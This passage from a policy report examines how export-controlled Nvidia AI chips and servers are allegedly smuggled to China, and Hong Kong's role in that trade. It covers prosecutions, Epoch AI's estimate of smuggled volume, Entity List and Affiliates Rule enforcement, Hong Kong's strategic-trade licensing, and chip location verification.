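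The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. When auditors came, the defendants allegedly showed them some of the thousands of non-working replicas they had placed in warehouses. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them onto the replicas.

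Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company, and reported that Alibaba was allegedly one of several final customers. Its sources were anonymous. Alibaba denied any involvement and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, of the other two, Chang has pleaded not guilty and Liaw was still denying the charges after Sun's plea.

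In the case over Supermicro-linked servers, the U.S. Department of Justice mentions Hong Kong only when explaining which destinations need a licence. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Nonpro Archive's detailed reading of the indictment, describes payments through New York financial institutions but no Hong Kong payer or stop.

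In the second case, Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles, was arrested on 1 October 2026. He is accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). He allegedly shipped them through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). In one transaction, Lui allegedly sent 27 servers worth $7.6 million to Kuala Lumpur, and an associate later told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer in China.

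Money from Hong Kong appears in two smaller cases. ALX Solutions, an American exporter, made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The U.S. Department of Justice says the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, and never from the freight companies. SFist (2025) reported that the defendants in a Florida case allegedly used a fake property company, Janford Realtor, to buy GPUs with almost $4 million that came from two companies registered in Hong Kong. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say 400 A100s went to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

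| Case | Alleged scale | Alleged route from the US | Reported source of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers sold, most of them diverted | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | The Southeast Asian buyer |
| EarthMade | Over $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Two shipping companies in Malaysia |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | Singapore and Malaysia | Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China |
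| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | Thailand and Malaysia | Two Hong Kong companies |

Neither the ALX route nor the Janford route is reported to include Hong Kong. But the payments suggest that tracing only freight routes would miss part of Hong Kong's role, as it would have missed Fortune Global's deposit.

### Black-market prices and Nvidia's objection

The $103 million shipment works out at about $51,000 per chip. Epoch AI lists a deal of the same size and puts the manufacturer's price at about $50 million, so the chips sold for roughly double. A broker calling himself William arranged 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. Another broker, Mike, handled 4,800 chips that cost $180 million from the manufacturer and sold for $230 million. That 28 per cent markup is well below Epoch AI's general range of 50 to 100 per cent, perhaps because the order was so large.

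The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls that April. Its reporters saw sales contracts and photographs of complete server racks, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It also argued that data centres built from smuggled products make no sense without its support, and repeated this after the Houston charges.

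The first of these statements now looks wrong, because Hsu and Sun have since pleaded guilty to smuggling-related charges. The argument about support is better. A company training a large model on thousands of GPUs deals with constant failures and would struggle without the manufacturer's help or spare parts. But much of the smuggled hardware is complete servers, so buyers don't have to assemble a system from parts, and many buyers want only a few servers. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. A laboratory with one or two servers can probably manage without Nvidia's support, and buyers who pay double the normal price presumably expect the hardware to work.

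### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a unit used to add up different chips. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent remotely.

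Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. The first starts with the chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or have gone missing. Supermicro accounts for half of these, and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, for most of the rest. Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

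The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, as a rough calculation shows. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers were diverted to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoint of each range leaves about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces the number to 153,000. Dividing by its median detection rate of 25 per cent quadruples that to about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity, gives a median of 530,000.

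The detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch AI bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33 per cent. It argues that detection should be easier than stopping goods at a border, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. The main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a note puts the upper end at 60 per cent. The rough calculation above gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 10 per cent and 190,000 at 80 per cent.

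The second method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (somewhere between about 200 and 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which it estimates at roughly a fifth of the total. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The final estimate combines the two methods but gives more weight to the first because it relies on specific cases.

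The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which is similar to Epoch AI's figure of 169,000. However, Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from the think tank, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

Neither method shows what share of the chips went through Hong Kong, because neither tracks the route a chip took. The first counts chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the second counts chips on sale in China, so both treat a chip that went through Hong Kong the same as one that went straight from Malaysia to Shenzhen.

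Only a few shipments have both a stated quantity and a reported Hong Kong leg: the 480 H100s in Hsu's first order, the roughly 2,000 chips in the Times report, the eight Keelung servers and ELB's 24 A100s. Together they come to about 2,600 H100-equivalents, less than 1 per cent of the 282,000 in Epoch AI's list of allegations. This total is a minimum rather than an estimate of Hong Kong's share, because it excludes the C4ADS shipments and the pallets addressed to Fortune Global, whose chip counts are unknown, as well as any chips crossing from Hong Kong into Shenzhen that journalists and investigators missed.

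## The Entity List and the policing of re-exports through Hong Kong

Unlike the defendants in Houston, Fortune Global was beyond the reach of an American court. Against foreign companies, BIS relies heavily on the Entity List, which it can use without a conviction or a charge. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add any company that it has "reasonable cause to believe" has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024). BIS does not have to notify a company before adding it.

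### What a listing adds

A Hong Kong company needs a licence to buy AI chips whether or not it is on the Entity List. But the usual listing covers everything subject to the EAR, so a listed company also loses access to ordinary American electronics and software, wherever it buys them. BIS normally reviews applications under a presumption of denial, so the company also loses the case-by-case review that other Hong Kong buyers get for H200s shipped from the United States.

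The larger effect is probably on sellers. Under the headquarters rule, a seller has to work out who ultimately owns its customer. To spot a listed company, the seller only has to search for its name, which exporters' screening software does automatically.

The licence requirement applies when the listed company is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user, but it does not clearly apply when the company only funds the purchase. Listing the two Hong Kong companies that allegedly funded the Janford purchases might therefore not have stopped the sales.

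### Hong Kong addresses and companies on the list

In June 2024 BIS began listing addresses without company names, and the first eight were all in Hong Kong. BIS linked the addresses to large shipments of sensitive goods to Russia. It explained that the owners of a shell company can easily dissolve it and form another, but each company needs a service provider to lend it an address and receive its post. Since the provider's name does not appear on export papers, BIS listed the address, so every company using it needs a licence. A provider that accepts one smuggler now puts its other clients at risk. BIS wanted to make it harder to find a provider "willing to lend the use of their address for unlawful trade", according to its *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression* (2024).

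An address listing covers fewer goods than the usual company listing. It applies to items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips, and to some other sensitive goods.

BIS has since listed ten more Hong Kong addresses, for a total of 18. According to Heinichen and Dulberg's *Hong Kong Addresses Added to Entity List*, BIS listed 15 of them for shipments to Russia and three for procurement for Iran. Five of the 18 are in one Mong Kok office block, the Ho King Commercial Centre, and BIS added them in three rounds between June 2024 and October 2025. Either shell companies kept moving to other rooms or BIS missed some of them the first time.

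The main listings with a Hong Kong connection and a known reason are as follows.

| Date | Hong Kong entries | Stated reason | Based on AI chip diversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Eight addresses | Transshipment to Russia | No |
| June 2024 | Duling Technology (HK) | Parts for drones that Russia uses in Ukraine | No |
| August and October 2024 | Seven addresses | Transshipment to Russia | No |
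| March 2025 | Two Inspur subsidiaries | Supercomputers for the Chinese military | No, though it concerns related hardware |
| October 2025 | Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong), Schmidt & Co. (HK), Feng Bao Trading Hong Kong | American components in drones used by Iranian proxies | No |
| October 2025 | Three addresses | Procurement for an Iranian defence company | No |

The listing of Inspur, one of China's largest makers of AI servers, is the most closely related to AI chips. BIS listed the parent group in 2023 and six subsidiaries in March 2025, two of which have Hong Kong in their names. BIS was concerned about what the group's computers were for, rather than about GPUs smuggled through Hong Kong.

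In September 2025, BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* added 32 entities, 23 of them under China, the heading that includes Hong Kong. The best-known were two mainland companies that BIS accused of acquiring chipmaking equipment for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

Arrow is an unusual case because its American parent is a large, long-established distributor of electronic components. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) linked Arrow's subsidiaries to purchases of some of the American parts in debris that investigators had recovered from drones operated by groups such as the Houthis. Arrow replied that its units fully complied with US rules. Within two weeks it announced that BIS would remove them from the list, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Firm Arrow Says Its Units To Be Removed from US Blacklist* (2025).

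In November 2025 BIS deleted Arrow China Electronics Trading and six aliases under the Hong Kong entry, citing new information and promises of better compliance. But the revised list in BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) still includes Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co., Ltd., with seven Hong Kong addresses. BIS gave no reason for keeping it. If other Arrow companies still use those addresses, exporters have to check that those companies are not acting for the listed one.

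### Megaspeed and the five-country licence

In November 2026, BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List over AI chips, including Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company behind many of the missing chips in Epoch AI's count. None of the seven entries is under Hong Kong, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any had taken place. The listing covers all items under the EAR, and license applications face a presumption of denial.

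The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and Commerce agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared. The listing came 17 months later. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business". Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges. Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

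*US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that these were the first additions to the list since October 2025. If that is right, BIS did not list Fortune Global in the year after the Houston charges became public. The trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in late October 2025 probably explains at least part of the gap.

A listing affects only companies that BIS already knows about. The new licence requirement for Thailand, Singapore and three other countries, which took effect four days before BIS filed the Megaspeed listing, also covers newly formed companies. In the Houston case, Lenovo would have had to apply for a licence to supply Hsu's fictitious Thai customer, which would have given BIS a chance to examine the order. The rule exempts companies with an American parent, so a smuggler might invent one for the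 customer. The five countries do not include Taiwan or Japan, though the eight Keelung servers allegedly went from Taiwan through Japan to Hong Kong.

### Companies that listed companies own

A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which extends a listing to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so it covers a Hong Kong firm if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 20 per cent. An exporter that cannot establish the percentage has to resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

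The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 under the trade truce. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed mainland company can set up a Hong Kong subsidiary to buy American goods that need no licence for China. It still cannot freely buy advanced chips this way, because the headquarters rule applies to the subsidiary.

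Even if it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would do little about nominees, because it is based on ownership, not control. If BIS listed Shengda, the Shenzhen company that probably controls Fortune Global, an exporter looking up Fortune Global would still find Wang Lei as its sole owner. BIS might argue that Shengda owned the shares indirectly, but it would need evidence of a private arrangement between Shengda and Wang, which the exporter would have no obvious reason to suspect.

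### Hong Kong's own controls

Hong Kong licenses trade in what it calls strategic commodities. According to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Trading Firms*, companies need a licence to import, export or transship them, and the more sensitive items need one even in transit. The Hong Kong Customs and Excise Department inspects cargo and prosecutes offenders. It says the controls are meant to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction while keeping advanced technology available for legitimate business.

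Hong Kong's list of strategic commodities follows international agreements, and the Trade and Industry Department's *Strategic Trade Controls Circular No. 5/2025* (2025) announced an update to reflect changes in them. The TPP thresholds are American, so a chip that meets them is not automatically on Hong Kong's list. The international lists cover some powerful computers, but the criterion is speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters much less for AI than for scientific simulation. Nvidia sharply reduced the B300's 64-bit speed, so a B300 server may fall outside Hong Kong's list even though the United States will not normally license it for China.

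The Hong Kong authorities promise more cooperation on listed goods than their public statements about sanctions suggest. In a letter to the Washington Post, the Hong Kong Government wrote that it would refuse a licence for re-export or transshipment "if we know that the originating country would not permit" the export. American officials could in principle use this commitment by warning Hong Kong about a particular shipment, but it would not help with goods declared as "adapters" or with hardware that is not on the list.

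Hong Kong generally says that it enforces only United Nations sanctions. In 2022, responding to remarks by US State Department officials, the government said that it did not implement other jurisdictions' measures, "nor does it have the legal authority to take action on unilateral sanctions" (*Govt responds to sanctions remarks* (2022)). Reuters' *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing* reports that it gave the same answer about goods bound for Russia. Chip controls are licensing rules rather than sanctions in the strict sense, but the United Nations has not adopted them either. By contrast, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the Megaspeed listing that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around American controls.

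The Chinese government objects to the rules themselves. After BIS announced the November 2026 rule, the commerce ministry said the United States had "abused export controls, and arbitrarily interfered in the normal trade and cooperation" between Chinese and foreign companies. It threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry complained of long-arm jurisdiction, according to 蔺's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026).

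The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit, since the American rules cover sales in which no American takes part. But China claimed similar jurisdiction in October 2025, when it announced controls on foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended those controls under the truce.

### How many companies BIS can check

Hong Kong's Companies Registry normally registers a company within an hour of an online application, so the owners of a shell company on the Entity List can set up another under a new name the same day. Opening a bank account often takes weeks, so a careful smuggler would keep a spare company ready.

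BIS works much more slowly. It carried out about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year and has had about a dozen export control officers abroad, including one in Hong Kong. Hong Kong has more than 1.4 million registered companies, so even if BIS had made all its checks there, it would have visited about one in a thousand.

The officers also need the host government's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which warns exporters that BIS could not confirm the company's legitimacy. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. This gives honest companies a reason to press for a visit, but an officer who arrives after the servers have gone to Shenzhen may find only a mailing address. Failed checks can still support a later listing, and BIS cited them as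 one reason for listing an office on Bonham Strand in August 2024.

BIS has also lost experienced people, including several senior career officials who left in 2025. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the November 2026 chip rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). That may reflect White House politics more than a staff shortage, but losing specialists is likely to slow licensing and investigations.

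### Better checks before and after a sale

Address listing works best against the cheap, interchangeable shell companies BIS designed it for. Its main weakness is that chip smugglers do not have to use shell companies. Fortune Global presented itself as a logistics firm, and ELB buys components for a large manufacturer, so neither obviously depends on a rented mailbox. Address listing would probably not have stopped the best-documented Hong Kong purchases. It also burdens honest tenants, and more listings would increase that burden. It is still worth keeping for use against shell companies.

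Before shipping hardware, sellers can ask the buyer for its registration papers, compare its address with the Companies Registry's records and search the Entity List, as Heinichen and Dulberg advise. These checks cost little compared with an order the size of Hsu's, but a properly registered Hong Kong company with a nominee owner would still pass them.

More seriously, the people doing the checking may want the sale to go through. Heinichen and Dulberg describe the case of Cheng Bo, a former sales manager at the Singapore distributor Avnet Asia. Prosecutors accuse Cheng of using a fictitious Hong Kong company to hide a Chinese military buyer of power amplifiers. Cheng is a fugitive, and Avnet Asia agreed to pay a $1.5 million fine over former employees' conduct. In Keelung, too, the person who vouched for the site inspection was allegedly part of the scheme. Sellers could reduce this risk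 by having an outside firm inspect the site and report to someone who earns nothing from the sale.

Location verification would check where a chip is after delivery. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. Relaying the message through another computer can only add delay, so a smuggler would have to extract the key to make a distant chip appear close.

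The method could not easily distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, but this does not matter because the licence requirement is the same for both. Taiwan is a harder case because Taipei is only about 250 kilometres from Fuzhou on the mainland. A chip in Taipei would have to respond within about 2.5 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou, and ordinary network delays could make it fail the test even though it was in Taipei.

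The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed to make location verification compulsory. Nvidia has objected to compulsory tracking and remote shutdown features, arguing that hackers could exploit them. It has developed monitoring software, but customers can choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would not. Nvidia's objection is weaker against a signed reply that reveals only a distance, because that is less dangerous than a remote off switch.

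The main difficulty is that a smuggler can keep the chips off the internet. A seller could treat a missing report as a warning and refuse further orders, but some legitimate customers, such as government laboratories, also run isolated networks and would need physical inspections instead. By the time a chip stops reporting, it may already be in Shenzhen, where American officials cannot seize it. But Hsu ordered his 300 baseboards within about two months of the first 60 leaving the country. If Lenovo had required those 60 to report from their declared American site within a month of delivery, it would have had reason to stop before taking Fortune Global's money.
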